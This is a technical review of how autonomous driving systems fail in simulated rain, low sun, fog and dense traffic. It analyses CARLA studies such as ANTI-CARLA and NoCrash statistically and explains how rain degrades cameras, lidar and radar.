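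Treated as separate samples, the two sets of runs differ by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 16. But both versions drove the same 80 scenes, so it is better to compare only the scenes in which their results differ. In the best case for retraining, the new version passed five scenes that the old one had failed and failed none that the old one had passed. If retraining had no effect, five differing scenes would all favor the same version one time in 16, so even this best case could be luck.

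The choice of scenes may also have favoured the retrained version. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA can behave differently on repeated runs of the same configuration. For example, if two pedestrians need the same starting point, the simulator creates only one. Some of the earlier failures probably happened by chance and would not recur. If the team counted those failures against the old version without rerunning them, any new version would have looked better.

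The experiment had no control retrained on 50 randomly chosen scenes, so the improvement could come from having more training data of any kind. The result is encouraging, but the experiment is too small to show that training on wet scenes at dusk fixes failures in those conditions.

### Failure counts in *ANTI-CARLA*

In *ANTI-CARLA*, Ramakrishna and colleagues ran 100 test cases with each sampler in each of two CARLA towns. These results count actual failures rather than relying on the high-risk label.

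| | Random | RNS | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 3 | 17 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 10 points | −1 to 21 |
| Town 5 | 13 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 8 points | −2 to 18 |
| Both towns | 30 of 200 | 48 of 200 | 9 points | 1 to 17 |

The interval for Town 3 comes from

$$0.27 - 0.17 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{100} + \frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{100}} = 0.10 \pm 0.11.$$

The results from each town alone are consistent with the two samplers finding failures equally often, but the combined results narrowly rule this out. The formula also treats the test cases as independent, while an RNS search that happens to find a failure early can collect several in the same place. The uncertainty about how well RNS performs is therefore somewhat larger than the formula gives.

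The paper also compares the camera controller with Transfuser, a system that combines camera images with lidar. On the same 100 test cases, Transfuser failed 23 times and the camera controller 13 times, even though rain in CARLA did not affect lidar readings. Most of Transfuser's failures were timeouts, meaning the car didn't finish its route in the time allowed. Waiting too long at a junction counts the same as hitting a pedestrian, so these totals do not show which system is safer. They also do not show whether lidar helps in the rain, because the comparison covers all weather at once.

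### How the search could have shaped the cluster

*ANTI-CARLA* gives no failure rate for any region, but the rules of RNS allow a rough estimate of how far the search itself concentrated the failures. If a scene next to a risky one is itself risky with probability $r$, a local search lasts on average

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^5 = \frac{1-r^6}{1-r}$$

scenes. In the risk-aware study, 66% of random scenes were high-risk, so RNS was almost always searching locally. To reach its reported 83%, $r$ has to be about 0.9. About three quarters of the 250 scenes would then come from local searches around some 40 risky scenes. The dense clusters in that paper's plots are largely what the algorithm produces by design.

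The effect was probably weaker in *ANTI-CARLA*. If only an actual failure set off a local search there, $r$ is 0.5 to 0.55, and only a fifth to a quarter of the test cases were local. For the hypothetical system that fails in 40% of wet-dusk cases and 10% of others, with wet dusk covering a quarter of the test space, RNS would raise wet dusk's share of failures from 57% to about 67%. So RNS exaggerates a difference that already exists. If the failure rate were the same everywhere, RNS would still produce small clumps of failures, but they would be as likely to form at dry noon as at wet dusk.

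The *ANTI-CARLA* searches also started at dusk. Under the RNS rules above, this matters little, because the first local search can add only a handful of cases before the sampler draws from the whole range again. But the specification file could also be read as limiting the change between all consecutive scenes, and then the starting point would matter much more. Under the file's limit of 2, a sun that starts on the horizon and moves by a random amount each time would average only about 9 degrees above it by the hundredth scene. Almost every test, and so almost every failure, would then have been run under a low sun.

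The 200 randomly drawn cases could settle much of this without new runs, if the sampler covered the whole range. About 50 of them should have had precipitation above 50 and the sun below 45 degrees. If 15 of the 30 failures were among those 50, for example, the failure rate would be 30% inside that region and 10% outside it. The confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 34 percentage points, which would be good evidence that failures are more common in that region.

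### Tunnels, red lights and difficult places

Weather did not cause every failure. Ramakrishna and colleagues show pictures of three failures, and in two of them it isn't raining. Three pictures are too few to estimate what share of failures happen without rain, but they show that some do. The paper also reports failures at traffic lights and in tunnels. A tunnel keeps out the rain and is dark at any hour, but if the simulation is set to rain and a low sun, a crash inside the tunnel still appears in the wet-dusk part of a plot.

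Difficult places could also create a weather cluster. In the risk-aware study, RNS keeps its next scene within 10 metres of the last risky one and in similar weather. If the car first meets a difficult junction on a wet evening, the sampler returns to that junction up to six times, always on a wet evening. The plot would then show a cluster at wet dusk, even though the junction caused it.

*CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator of the same name, found that driving systems coped with new weather much better than with a new town. A system trained by imitation did about as well in unfamiliar weather as in the weather it had trained on, but every system tested had difficulty in a new town.

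The risk-aware study also blurred or partly covered the camera image in some scenes, with no limit on how these faults could change from one scene to the next. Camera faults that happened to coincide with rain may therefore have contributed to the risk in its high-risk scenes.

### The same kind of controller in wet and dry sunsets

Better evidence on wet sunsets comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran their controller on the same routes in each kind of weather. They tested it in the four kinds of weather used in its training and in two that were not, sunset after rain and sunset with soft rain. They counted a collision above a set force as a failure. The figures below are from CARLA version 0.9.6, for a town that was also not used in training.

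| | Training weathers | Wet sunsets |
|---|---|---|
| Camera controller, empty roads | 100% success | 70% |
| Camera controller, regular traffic | 94% | 62% |
| Map-based program, empty roads | 100% | 100% |
| Map-based program, regular traffic | 95% | 93% |

The training weathers include heavy rain at noon and clear sunset. On empty roads the controller completed every run in both, so neither heavy rain nor a low sun alone caused it to fail. In wet sunsets it failed 30% of the time. The program that drives from a perfect map did almost equally well in all weathers, so the controller's failures in wet sunsets came from difficulty seeing rather than harder driving conditions.

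These tests used the same routes in every weather, so neither an adaptive sampler nor a difficult junction can explain the gap. Much of it may be due to unfamiliarity, since the controller was trained on wet roads at noon and dry roads at sunset, but never on the glare of a low sun on wet tarmac. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) used the same four training weathers for a later system and again kept wet and rainy sunsets for testing.

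The gap also depends on the simulator, as the 30-point drop appeared only with the new graphics. In version 0.9.5, which had older graphics, the camera controller succeeded in 100% of runs on empty roads in both weather groups, and in 96% and 94% with regular traffic.

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained four driving agents in clear noon weather and measured how far each drove without a collision. Hard rain at noon shortened the distance by 31% to 35% for three of them and by 10% for the fourth, although the results varied widely between runs. At sunset, every agent except the paper's own struggled. Some of the test weathers included slippery surfaces, so poor visibility may not explain all of the lost distance.

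This evidence makes it likely that the camera controller in *ANTI-CARLA* drives worse in rain under a low sun, at least if its training weathers resembled the original ones. The size of the effect is unknown, and most of the support for it comes from soft rain and wet roads, not the heavy rain in the *ANTI-CARLA* claim. The *ANTI-CARLA* searches did not cover night.

### Searches since 2022

No independent team appears to have repeated the wet-dusk search. Recent work has focused on better ways to find failures. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of samplers to look for scenarios that make a driving system fail. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as a planning problem and joins partial simulations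 into a path that ends in a failure. This method outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car that avoids obstacles with a neural network.

Other searches don't vary the weather. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) concentrates its tests near moments of predicted misbehavior, but it uses one fixed adverse-weather setting, with the sun at 45 degrees. Such a search can find failures in bad weather, but it can't compare different sun altitudes or rain settings.

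A replication would now take fairly little computing time. *PCLA* (2025) is an open-source framework that runs nine pretrained driving agents in any CARLA scenario, so a tester could test several of them on the same routes in dry noon, wet noon, dry dusk and wet dusk. The tester would need about 120 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 15% to 30%. At five minutes per run, testing one agent in all four conditions would take about 40 hours on a single computer, and testing all nine would take about 15 days.

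## Simulation experiments that vary conditions systematically, including traffic density

A designed experiment fixes its conditions in advance and runs a set number of test cases in each, so the failure rate in a condition no longer depends on where a sampler chose to look. The comparison of dry noon, wet noon, dry dusk and wet dusk suggested above is a small designed experiment. It can also show whether rain and dusk interact, meaning that together they do more harm (or less) than the sum of what each does alone. If $p$ is the failure rate in each condition, the interaction is

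$$I = p_{\text{wet dusk}} - p_{\text{wet noon}} - p_{\text{dry dusk}} + p_{\text{dry noon}}.$$

Suppose a system fails in 10% of runs at dry noon, 20% at wet noon and 20% at dry dusk. If the effects of rain and dusk add, it will fail in 30% of runs at wet dusk. If it instead fails in 50%, the interaction is 20 percentage points, and testing rain and dusk separately would not have revealed it. The size of the interaction also depends on whether the effects are expected to add or multiply. Rain and dusk each double the failure rate here, so a rate of 40% at wet dusk would be 10 points above the additive prediction but equal to the multiplicative one.

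Interactions take more runs to measure than average effects. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions and failure rates near 20%, the 95% interval is about ±8 percentage points for the average effect of rain but about ±16 points for the interaction. Narrowing the interaction's interval to ±8 points takes 400 runs per condition.

### Puddles, friction and a strict detector

In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) built a sampler that spreads its tests evenly. It divides the range of each test variable into bins, counts how often it has used each bin and favours the ones it has used least. The sampler is passive, meaning that it does not use failures to choose tests.

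The tests took place at a T-junction in CARLA, where one other car always arrived on a conflicting path. They varied the cars' starting points and destinations, in 12 combinations, and eight environmental variables with six bins each: road friction, precipitation, puddles (CARLA's "precipitation deposits"), wetness, cloudiness, wind and two fog settings. Sun altitude was not varied, so the study provides no evidence about dusk. The car under test used one camera and an off-the-shelf neural network to detect the other car. If the other car filled enough of the image and was near enough to its centre, the software applied the emergency brakes.

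The car crashed in 30 of 100 runs. Its failure rate rose as puddles covered more of the road, and Tahir and Alexander attribute the rise to noise in the camera image. The rate hardly changed with friction, even on the most slippery roads tested. One likely reason is that friction matters only when a car brakes, and a car won't brake for a danger it hasn't detected.

They then planted three faults in the software, one at a time, and reran the same situations. The table also includes their comparison with random sampling.

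| Planted fault | Crashes in 100 runs, even sampling | Crashes in 100 runs, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Accepts only detections with at least 95% confidence | 58 | 69 |
| Reacts only to a car in the exact centre of the image | 51 | 54 |
| Reacts only to a car that is extremely close | 37 | 40 |

The 95% threshold nearly doubled the crashes under even sampling, and the failure rate was especially high where there were many puddles. The network probably still picked out the other car in many of those images, but with too little confidence to pass the threshold. A poor software setting can therefore look like a weather problem. An engineer who saw only that crashes clustered on flooded roads might collect more training images of them, even if a lower threshold would prevent many of the crashes. Lowering the threshold would also make the vehicle brake more often for cars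 that aren't there.

The study is too small to settle whether friction affects the failure rate, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The 100 runs are split across six bins, so each bin has about 17, and a failure rate of 30% in one bin has an interval of roughly ±22 points. The data also can't show interactions between weather settings, because two variables with six bins each have 36 combinations, with fewer than three runs per combination on average. Tahir and Alexander leave those interactions to future work.

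### The direction of the sun

In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) tested Openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. They put a real Toyota RAV4 on rollers and fed Openpilot camera images from CARLA while it controlled the car. In one test, the car accelerated to 30 miles per hour towards a stationary vehicle 125 metres ahead. The team had switched off the radar, so Openpilot had to stop using only the camera. They ran the test five times for each combination of weather and stationary vehicle.

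Openpilot stopped most safely when the sun was low and directly ahead, whether the stationary vehicle was a black sedan or an ambulance. With the sedan, heavy rain and light fog in mid-afternoon also gave safer stops than a clear sunset, and some runs at night ended in collisions. The differences followed Openpilot's distance estimates, and the more it overestimated the gap to the vehicle ahead, the closer it came to a collision, with a correlation of −0.89 over 45 runs.

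To study the sun's effect more closely, the team replayed one recorded approach 333 times under clear skies. They varied the sun's altitude from 0 to 90 degrees and its compass direction (azimuth) through the full circle. Because the car followed a fixed path, they measured errors in Openpilot's distance estimates rather than crashes. A sun straight ahead lowered the estimates, which makes Openpilot brake earlier. A sun behind the car and to its right raised them, and the team suspects that shadows from roadside pillars were the cause. They couldn't explain why glare helped, because Openpilot's vision network is proprietary.

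These results come from one stretch of road and one driving system, so glare may well be harmful elsewhere. But they show that "low sun" covers several conditions with opposite effects. If testers vary only the sun's altitude, as in *ANTI-CARLA*, the direction of the light relative to the car depends on which way each road runs. A cluster of failures at low sun could then come from a few streets with awkward shadows.

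In another 95 replayed runs, Beck and colleagues combined CARLA's heaviest rain with fog settings from 5 to 100. Fog had little effect up to about 40, but above that Openpilot increasingly overestimated the distance. The team estimates that crashes would become imminent above 60. All the runs had heavy rain, so they can't show whether fog does more harm in rain than in dry air.

There were fewer dangerous stops when CARLA's simulated car replaced the real car on the rollers. The team had not fully tuned the simulated car to match the real one's response, and a purely simulated test would have missed several of the collisions.

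### Fog, darkness and a hidden stop sign

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, comes closer to a complete designed experiment. It gave cloudiness, precipitation, fog density, sun altitude and sun azimuth three values each and combined them all with four levels of obstruction, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Any combination of two weather or sun values, such as the densest fog and the lowest sun, occurs in 108 of them.

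In each scenario, a simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five object detectors processed its camera images. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road. The detectors did not control the car, so the study tested only perception.

Vassilev and colleagues measured how much the detectors' confidence varied. Fog density and sun altitude had the greatest effect, ahead of rain, and confidence varied most in the densest fog with the sun at −10 degrees. The other two sun altitudes were about 23 and 57 degrees, so the scenarios covered night and day but not dusk. Fog at night would also produce the most variation if the two effects simply added together. The 972 scenarios could show whether the effects also interact, but the team maps the combinations without calculating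 whether fog's effect differs between night and day.

Disagreement between detectors is also an imperfect indicator of danger. In a test with a real car at 25 miles per hour, a person partly hid the sign. Until the car was inside its stopping distance, the detectors closely agreed that there was no sign.

Vassilev and colleagues describe four scenarios in which a parked ambulance partly hides the sign:

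| Weather and light | Approximate distance at which confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 13.5 m |
| Rain at 67, night | 12.5 m |
| Rain at 67, some cloud, day | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain at 33, fog at 33, heavy cloud, night | 11 to 12 m |

In clear weather with nothing in the way, the detectors passed well before 25.55 metres. The ambulance alone cut the detection distance to about half the stopping distance, and bad weather reduced it by only another metre or two. Four selected cases can't establish a general rule, but here the effects of obstruction and weather seem to overlap, since rain makes little difference to a sign already barely visible to the camera.

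### Traffic density in the NoCrash benchmark

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced NoCrash, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator that isolates the effect of traffic. A driving system attempts the same 25 routes on empty roads, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The benchmark repeats these tests in two towns and six kinds of weather, and keeps one town and two kinds of weather out of the training data. An attempt fails if the car has more than a light collision or runs out of time.

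*Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023) gives regular traffic as 15 vehicles and 50 pedestrians, and dense traffic as 70 vehicles and 150 pedestrians. In the smaller NoCrash town, which has about 1.4 kilometres of road, those vehicle counts would be about 11 and 50 per kilometre.

Codevilla and colleagues found that no system handled dense traffic reliably. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports success rates for three earlier systems and for a new agent that learned by trial and error in the simulator:

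| System and town | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system, training town | 96% | 87% | 42% |
| Best earlier system, new town | 72% | 49% | 21% |
| New agent, training town | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| New agent, new town | 100% | 98% | 91% |

Going from empty roads to dense traffic lowered the best earlier system's success rate by 55 percentage points in the training town and 51 in the new one. The drop in points was no larger in the unfamiliar town, but the proportional drop was, since the system kept 43% of its successes in the training town and only 29% in the new one. The new agent's results show that even dense traffic is manageable in simulation. However, its best variant used a compact description of the scene instead of the camera image, so these results provide little evidence of how well a camera system could do.

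Some failures in dense traffic may not be driving errors. According to *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the default dense setting always leads to deadlocks at junctions, and a car stuck in one can run out of time without making a mistake. The new agent's 95% result suggests that deadlocks did not ruin many of its runs, but a fair comparison of traffic levels still needs to count timeouts and collisions separately.

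Chen and colleagues' results for wet sunsets come from the same benchmark, so they allow a rough test for an interaction between weather and traffic. In familiar weather, their camera controller failed in 0% of runs on empty roads and 6% in regular traffic. In wet sunsets, it failed in 30% on empty roads and 38% in regular traffic. The separate effects sum to 36 percentage points, so the interaction is only 2 points. If the controller drove each of the 25 routes once per kind of weather, the interval around that figure is about ±19 points. The effects of moderate traffic and unfamiliar weather therefore seem roughly additive, although a sizeable interaction remains possible.

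### Why traffic acts differently from weather

Rain changes what reaches the camera. Other vehicles leave the signal itself intact, but they give the system more to deal with. On a busy route, a car meets more vehicles and pedestrians that it could hit. If it mishandles each encounter with probability $p$, and the encounters are independent, its chance of failing at least once in $n$ encounters is

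$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a system mishandles 1% of encounters in dry weather and 3% in rain. A quiet route has 5 encounters and a busy one has 30.

| | Quiet route | Busy route |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5% fail | 26% fail |
| Rain | 14% fail | 60% fail |

Adding the separate effects of rain and traffic predicts a failure rate of 35% on the busy route in rain, so the interaction is 25 points. But each encounter in rain is no more dangerous on the busy route than on the quiet one. A tester who records only whether each run failed can't distinguish this case from one in which traffic makes the rain harder to handle. Counting the encounters in each run would distinguish the two cases.

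Traffic can also make individual encounters harder. A van may hide a pedestrian until the last moment, as the ambulance hid the stop sign. Dense traffic also leaves less room to recover from a mistake. A car that drifts across the centre line on an empty road can steer back, but in dense traffic it may hit an oncoming vehicle. Dense traffic is often slow, though, which gives the system more time to react and makes collisions less severe.

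Results also vary between repeated CARLA runs, which makes traffic levels harder to compare. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that this variation persists even when the tester fixes the traffic's random seed, the number meant to make the traffic reproducible. Codevilla and colleagues found that changing only a driving network's initial values, or the order of its training examples, could noticeably change its performance. A comparison between light and dense traffic therefore needs repeated runs, preferably with several separately trained copies of the system.

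### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

Recent closed-loop benchmarks, which run the whole loop from sensors to steering, cover many kinds of weather and traffic, but few vary one while holding the other fixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) recommends long, representative routes for normal conditions and separate tests for rare, critical situations, and notes that covering both makes testing extremely complex.

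*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares two CARLA benchmarks, LAV and Longest6. LAV is the easier of the two, even though it uses towns the system hasn't seen in training and Longest6 uses familiar ones. The paper attributes the difference to the denser traffic in Longest6. That is plausible, but the Longest6 routes are also longer, which gives a system more chances to fail at any traffic density.

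The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates 800 real traffic scenarios at 15 urban junctions, with six kinds of weather and times from early morning to late night, including peak hours. Because the traffic comes from recordings, rush hour occurs when it did on the real street. This makes the tests more realistic, but it makes the effects of traffic and light harder to separate.

In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) use 76 roadwork scenarios in the CARLA simulator, repeating each in clear, foggy and stormy weather with the same road layout. They score each drive by the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. On the 211 routes with results for all the systems compared, their camera system averaged 63.0, a version with lidar averaged 64.4, and two existing systems averaged 59.3 and 26.1.

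These averages pool all three kinds of weather, so they do not measure the harm done by fog or storms alone. But lidar added only 1.4 points, even though CARLA's standard weather settings do not affect lidar readings. Poor visibility may not have been the main difficulty on these routes, or the system may have made little use of its lidar, since it was designed to use lidar cautiously.

*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence that bad weather causes failures by impairing perception. The tests used CILRS, a camera-based driving network that Codevilla and colleagues had introduced with NoCrash. Adding thermal information to its images raised its success rate by 39 to 44 percentage points in heavy fog and in night-time glare, in both of the towns tested. CILRS had no extra training, so most of the runs it gained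 must have failed before because of its visual input. The experiment has yet to be repeated with a real thermal sensor.

To test whether dense traffic, fog and darkness are more dangerous together than their separate effects would predict, an experiment must cover all eight combinations of light or dense traffic, clear air or fog, and day or night. None of these closed-loop experiments does. A low score with all three conditions present would not show an interaction, because three separate harms can produce a low score without one.

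### Planning failures in good visibility

Some systems fail even when they have all the information they need. The map-based program of Chen and colleagues, which did not depend on a camera, still failed 5% of runs in regular traffic in the training weathers. Those failures must come from planning or control, or from other road users it could not avoid. Tahir and Alexander describe a crash of this last kind, in which the other car suddenly turned into the path of the car under test.

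Codevilla and colleagues identify another planning failure, the "inertia problem". In their training data, a stationary car, for example one at a red light, nearly always stays still a moment later. A network that imitates these data can learn to stay still whenever the car is stationary, and then fail to set off when the road is clear. Cars stop more often in dense traffic, so this fault has more chances to occur there, whatever the weather.

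*Beyond Infraction Scores* tests the opposite mistake, driving on when the car should wait. In 29 situations that called for waiting for oncoming traffic, the expert driver used for comparison waited in 13. The best learned system, TFv6, waited in 6 and BridgeDrive waited in 3, while the other learned systems never waited. A system that never waits has probably not learned to, though a car can also fail to wait because it did not detect the oncoming cars. BridgeDrive still had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, so a good overall score can hide this fault.

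## What rain and low light do to cameras, lidar and radar

The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that camera-based systems fail in wet sunsets mainly because the road is harder to see. But CARLA's developers aimed for rain that looks right and did not calculate how water weakens and bends light, so optics and measurements on real sensors are a better guide to which effects are large. At the distances that matter in a city, rain in the air causes a fairly small part of the problem, while water on the sensor and on the road causes much of it.

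### Contrast through rain

Raindrops scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and they scatter other light, mostly from the sky, into it. Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, describe both effects with a standard formula for visibility. If an object has brightness $J$ and the light scattered by the air has brightness $A$, a camera at distance $d$ records

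$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1-e^{-\beta d}\right),$$

where the extinction coefficient $\beta$ is the rate at which light disappears per metre. The second term is the same for the object and for whatever is just behind it. The difference between them therefore shrinks exponentially with distance:

$$I - I_{\text{background}} = (J - J_{\text{background}})\, e^{-\beta d}.$$

Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, give a relation between rainfall $r$, in millimetres per hour, and the loss of laser light in decibels (dB) per kilometre:

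$$\alpha = 1.45\, r^{0.64}.$$

It matches measurements to within about 25%. A loss of 3 dB halves the light and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it. Raindrops are about a thousand times larger than the wavelengths of both laser and visible light, so a camera should lose light at roughly the same rate. (Dividing $\alpha$ by 4,343 gives $\beta$ per metre.)

Rain attenuates light by 6.3 dB/km at 10 mm/h and by 17.7 dB/km at 50 mm/h, the top of the heavy-rain class in PAS 1883. An object 60 metres away keeps 92% of its contrast at 10 mm/h and 78% at 50 mm/h. At 200 metres, it keeps 75% and 44%. So even at 50 mm/h, the rain in the air should not by itself hide a car 60 metres ahead.

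Individual drops also leave streaks. A drop falling at 6 m/s leaves a streak 6 centimetres long during a 10-millisecond (ms) exposure. Streaks close to the lens are wide and blurred and can hide a distant pedestrian, but they appear in a different place in each frame, so software that compares several frames can ignore many of them.

### Drops on the glass and reflections from the road

A drop on the windscreen stays in the camera's picture until a wiper removes it. A drop 4 millimetres wide and 10 centimetres in front of the lens covers the same angle as a car 1.8 metres wide at 45 metres. The drop also acts as a strong lens, bending light from elsewhere in the scene into that part of the picture. Hamzeh and Rawashdeh list object recognition, traffic sign recognition and localization among the tasks that this distortion affects. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse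 Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) states that a single drop on the lens can incapacitate a camera of any resolution.

*A review of the impact of rain on camera-based perception* (2023) follows the image from the object, through the air, to the sensor, which separates the effects of rain in the air from those of drops on the glass. *A Study on the Impact of Rain on Object Detection* points out that earlier work generally measured the performance of whole detection systems. If such a system misses a car in the rain, its score alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused the miss.

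Wet roads affect cameras even after the rain stops. Dry tarmac scatters light in every direction, but a smooth film of water acts partly as a mirror. Water reflects about 2% of the light when seen from directly above, but about three quarters at the very shallow angle from which a camera 1.3 metres high views the road 30 metres ahead. The picture then contains upside-down reflections of tail lamps, traffic signals and bright sky, which can obscure the lane markings. The car's headlamps also help less, because the water reflects much of their light forwards, away from the camera. Many road markings contain glass beads that send light back towards its source, but the beads work poorly under water.

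In test-track measurements by Li and colleagues, a camera estimated the sideways position of other cars with an average error of 2 centimetres on a dry road and 11 centimetres on a waterlogged one, with no rain falling in either case. They attribute the larger error to reflections and glare. The spread of the errors was the same on both surfaces, so the wet road seems to have shifted the camera's estimates in one direction.

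### Loss of laser light

A lidar pulse has to cross the rain twice, so the power that returns from a target at distance $R$ is

$$P(R) = \frac{C\rho}{R^2}\, e^{-2\alpha R},$$

where $C$ is a constant for the sensor, $\rho$ is the target's reflectivity and $\alpha$ is now the loss per metre. The table applies the relation from Kilic and colleagues to a target that the lidar can just detect at 100 metres in dry air.

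| Rainfall | Loss in air | Light left after 100 m out and back | Greatest detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 6.3 dB/km | 75% | 88 m |
| 50 mm/h | 17.7 dB/km | 44% | 74 m |

*Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS* (Goodin, Carruth and colleagues, 2019) fits a competing formula, $\alpha = 0.01\, r^{0.6}$ per metre, to published measurements from one commercial lidar. At 10 mm/h, this formula gives 27 times the loss in the table, which would cut the detection distance from 100 metres to 30.

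The larger value seems too high to be loss in air alone. If visible light faded that quickly, the optical range at 10 mm/h would be about 75 metres, as in dense fog, but drivers can see much further than that in such rain. The fitted relation probably includes other losses. A thin film of water makes a target look darker and reflect less laser light, as *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) explains, and there may also have been water on the sensor. The relation could still describe that particular lidar well, but a simulation that used it for the air and then added a separate model of wet surfaces would count the same loss twice.

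No formula can predict lidar attenuation exactly from rainfall alone, because the same amount of water blocks more light when it falls as many small drops than as fewer large ones. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) describes an earlier attempt to estimate rainfall from lidar attenuation, which had a relative error of 55%.

Lidar can also lose some of its light and still detect a target. Goodin and colleagues used their steep relation to simulate driving towards a concrete barrier about 1 metre tall and 2 metres wide. Rain didn't affect the detection distance until it reached 17 mm/h, and at 45 mm/h it shortened the distance by only 6 metres compared with dry weather. In dry air, the distance depended on factors such as the spacing of the laser beams and the software's ability to separate the barrier from the ground.

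### False returns and water on the lidar's cover

A raindrop can reflect enough laser light for the lidar to record an object that isn't there, most likely when the drop is close to the sensor. If a beam widens by 3 millimetres for every metre it travels, it is 6 millimetres wide at 2 metres, and a 3 millimetre drop intercepts a quarter of it. At 20 metres the same drop intercepts only 0.25%, and the light it reflects has spread over a hundred times the area by the time it returns. Ignoring losses in the air, the echo from 20 metres is 10,000 times weaker than the echo from 2 metres. If the lidar keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, the echo from a nearby drop can also replace the one from the real target behind it. Zhang and colleagues note that many lidars can record the last echo instead, which works better in fog.

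Sources disagree on how often rain causes false lidar returns. Goodin and colleagues cite studies in which false returns were very unlikely with modern automotive lidars, and leave such returns out of their model. But Zhang and colleagues report that in tests in a Japanese weather chamber, most lidars recorded the sprinkler water as vertical cylinders. Both can be right, because a sprinkler concentrates its water in a jet. Kilic and colleagues explain that a group of drops inside one pulse can confuse a lidar even if no single drop reflects enough light to do so.

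Tyre spray has smaller drops than ordinary rain, so the same amount of water blocks and reflects more light. If the drops are a tenth as wide, there are a thousand times as many, with ten times the total cross-section. Spray also hangs just behind other vehicles, where software can misclassify it as part of the vehicle or as a solid obstacle.

Water on the lidar's cover can matter more than either effect in the air. *A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* (2026) tested more than 35 cover materials in a wind tunnel, using wind speed to represent driving speed. The target was only 3.3 metres from the lidar. By the relation above, even rain of 100 mm/h would remove only about 4% of the light over that distance, so water on the cover must have caused nearly all the missing points.

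The cover material made a large difference. With covers on which water spreads into a flat film, the lidar lost points gradually as the rain grew heavier. Ordinary water-repellent covers did worst, because the water stayed on them as rounded drops that acted as lenses. A coating that helps a human driver see through a windscreen can therefore make a lidar perform worse. Extremely water-repellent covers shed nearly all their drops and performed best.

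Driving also increases how much water hits a forward-facing cover. If drops fall straight down at 6 m/s and the car drives at 15 m/s, an upright cover receives 2.5 times as much water per square metre as the road does. Rain of 10 mm/h then wets the cover as much as rain of 25 mm/h wets level ground. In still air, the same cover on a parked car would receive almost no water, so tests with a parked car can miss much of this effect.

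### Radar's range and resolution

Rain weakens automotive radar, despite radar's reputation for working in any weather. The wavelength is usually about 4 millimetres, which is far larger than a fog droplet, so fog causes little loss. Raindrops are closer to the wavelength in size, typically 0.5 to 5 millimetres across, and weaken the signal more. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which rain of 10 mm/h attenuates radar by about 5.9 dB/km and lidar by about 5.0 dB/km. Srivastav and Mandal (2023) calculate in *Radars for Autonomous Driving* that both sensors still work well despite attenuation in heavy rain, whereas fog weakens lidar badly and leaves radar almost unaffected.

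Some comparisons overstate radar's advantage over lidar in rain. Zhang and colleagues put radar's loss at about 10 dB/km in rain of 25 mm/h and lidar's at about 35 dB/km, but their lidar figure is for visibility below half a kilometre. For rain of 25 mm/h, the relation from Kilic and colleagues gives a lidar loss of about 11 dB/km and a visibility of over a kilometre.

Rain shortens radar's range less than lidar's, even when both lose similar amounts of signal in the air. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so moving 10% closer to a target raises the received power by about 52%. For a lidar whose whole beam lands on the target, the increase is only 23%. If a radar can just detect a target at 100 metres in dry weather, it can detect the same target at about 94 metres in rain of 10 mm/h and 84 metres in 50 mm/h. The equivalent distances for lidar are 88 and 74 metres. Isolated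 drops on the radar's cover are also too small to act as lenses for its waves, although Li and colleagues note that a continuous film of water can cause a considerable loss.

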